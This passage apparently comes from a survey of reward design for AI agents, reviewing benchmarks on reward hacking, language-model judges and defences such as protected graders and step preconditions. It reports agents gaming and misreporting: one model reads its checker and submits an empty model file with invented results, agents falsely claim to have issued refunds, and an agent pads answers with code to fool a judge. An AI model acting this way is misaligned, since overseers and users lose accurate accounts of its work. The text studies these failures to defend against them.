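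Their agent outperformed the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven sets of general questions, for example by 67.2 to 61.7 on HotpotQA, as scored by a language model. But the inserted passages don't have to be true, so this reward trains the agent to notice relevant evidence more than to judge its reliability.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested whether 13 language models would take shortcuts in longer tasks, such as cleaning data and training a model on it. Each of the four kinds of task has six steps and can always be solved honestly. Thaman recorded every command and file access and used fixed rules to identify shortcuts. In one attempt, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work, saw that the program never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

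The share of runs with a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most common shortcut, at 31 percent of the total, was skipping or forging earlier steps, which is similar to faking plot events. Shortcuts became much more common in chains of five or more tasks. Thaman attributes this to the fifth step in each kind of task, the first one the agent can't check for itself.

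Making the tasks harder also increased cheating. On versions that took about twice as many actions to complete honestly, the two Claude models took shortcuts in 1.8 and 1.2 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 22.3 percent. The Claude models' increases are too small to be significant individually, but no model's rate fell. This fits the errand calculation, in which faking an event becomes more attractive as the real one takes longer.

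Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the files used for grading, restricting the agents' access to other files, varying the intermediate results and verifying each step. The average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The agents could evidently do most of the work without faking it.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave newer models than these machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. The models took the shortcuts in 57.1 percent of runs, with rates ranging from 20.8 percent for a Kimi model to 76.1 percent for a Claude model. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because Thaman added no deliberate weaknesses, but the newer results give no reason to think the problem has gone away.

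### Language models as event detectors

A language model can distinguish showing a gun from seeing someone, so it should make a better detector than word vectors. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of agents using a computer. People labelled every step of 305 tasks, which contained 2,814 subgoals. A language model then received the screenshots from a whole attempt and had to identify which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether it was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

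The table gives macro-F1 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best judge overall, and for a second person who labelled the same steps independently. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels, and a perfect judge would score 100.

| Question | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the step aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
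| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

This is encouraging for event rewards, which depend only on whether an event is complete. A potential that gives credit for partial progress requires the harder judgement. The completion score somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy, because it includes only steps where the judge had already answered the earlier questions correctly. But the judge also correctly identified whether a subgoal was eventually completed in 94.1 percent of cases, compared with 95.6 percent for the person.

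Judges can do much worse at detecting an agent's false claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts at customer-service tasks by agents from eight model families. In 36 percent, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund.

Advani used five language models as judges to tell these false claims from real successes. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC, even with the full task requirements. AUROC is the chance that a judge finds a random false claim more suspicious than a random success, so guessing scores 0.5. Confident closing words made the judges more likely to believe the agent. When the judges saw only the customer's requests and the tools' replies, the best score was still only 0.605.

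The judges in Advani's study were older than GPT-5.6 Sol and worked from text instead of screenshots, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. A judge's accuracy also depends on what it has to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct attempts at a simulated support desk. Some faults left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply couldn't distinguish these attempts from the originals. It flagged 34 to 76 percent of them, depending on the fault, and flagged the corresponding correct attempts just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 correct attempts.

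*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges relying on screenshots missed changes that weren't visible, such as an item deleted from a database. They also accepted screens that merely looked like the right one, and tasks that the agent had only partly completed.

None of the agents in these tests were being trained to get the judge's approval. During training, an agent can search for the judge's weaknesses over thousands of attempts. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent whose reward depended partly on a language model judge. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept them wrongly. An additional check on the style of the answers stopped this particular trick. A detector's accuracy on ordinary attempts is therefore only an upper estimate of how well it will work as a reward.

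### Checks that are harder to fake

One defence is to look for an event's lasting effects instead of its outward signs. In the errand, the detector could look for the prescription in the clinic's records, provided the agent can't edit them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) takes this approach with programming agents. Its checker rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs it without permission to change the reward or read the expected answers. If the build fails or some of the tests don't run, the agent gets zero.

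Judges can also inspect the world directly. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the judge sends an agent to gather evidence from the live environment instead of relying on a record of the attempt. Advani's study gives some indirect support for direct checking. In the one set of tasks where the simulated customer could check the result, 3 percent of failures involved a false claim, compared with 45 and 48 percent in the other two sets. But the sets also differed in other ways.

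Many story events, however, leave no lasting effects. Nothing in the bank changes after John approaches Sally, and a shop keeps no record of a customer waiting in line. Designers often hope agents will learn manners like these from stories. Different events can also have the same effect. A sale and a theft both leave the pharmacy's shelf empty, so the detector would also have to check the cash register to tell them apart.

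Another defence is to check an event's preconditions. For example, a prescription might count only after a successful examination. When *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) checked the procedure as well as the result on a set of retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79 to 58 percent, and a Mistral model's fell from 68 to 16 percent.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) specifies conditions that should hold before and after each stage of a programming task. Code checks the conditions it can, and a language model judges the rest. The paper warns that agents may learn "ritualistic behaviors" to satisfy the judge, such as running the same test several times when a stage calls for repeated attempts at a repair. It therefore uses fixed rules to penalize pointless commands and repetition, and never rewards an agent for avoiding them.

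They also limit the reward for each stage. A successful attempt gets 1 and a failed one −1. Each stage adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. A failed attempt that fakes every stage therefore gets −0.8, less than the 0.5 for a successful attempt that passes none of them. But this limit doesn't help when every attempt at a task fails. The training method compares attempts with one another and rescales the differences, so a faked stage can then look like a large improvement.

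Preconditions are also hard to get from stories. A storyteller who writes that John got a prescription doesn't list what makes it valid. An engineer or a language model has to supply those conditions, which brings back some of the work that using stories was supposed to avoid.

Another defence is to make later events depend on earlier ones. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent has to find an unusual period in a log, list the records from that period and then retrieve their contents. The checker recomputes the earlier results and rejects later work that doesn't follow from them, so even a plausible-looking invented list won't lead to the right contents. A trajectory tree doesn't protect against this by itself, because it checks the order of the detector's reports, not whether one event made the next possible.

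Requiring a real prescription to buy the drugs isn't enough to discourage forgery if the agent has already been rewarded for the forged one. Suppose the pharmacist refuses the forgery, and the agent has to go back to the doctor before it can buy the drugs. With γ at 0.9, forging first and getting a real prescription later still returns 20.9, compared with 19.4 for the honest errand, because the forgery earns its reward at step 4 and the agent loses time on the extra trip only much later. Taking back the 10 points when the pharmacist refuses wouldn't fully cancel the gain. After discounting, gaining 10 points at step 4 adds 7.3 to the return, while losing 10 at step 11 subtracts only 3.5.

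The designer could instead withhold the reward for the prescription until the pharmacist accepts it. Forging would then earn nothing and waste a step. But an honest agent that visits the doctor at step 6 wouldn't get its reward until it buys the drugs at step 15, which would make it harder for the agent to learn that the visit was worthwhile.
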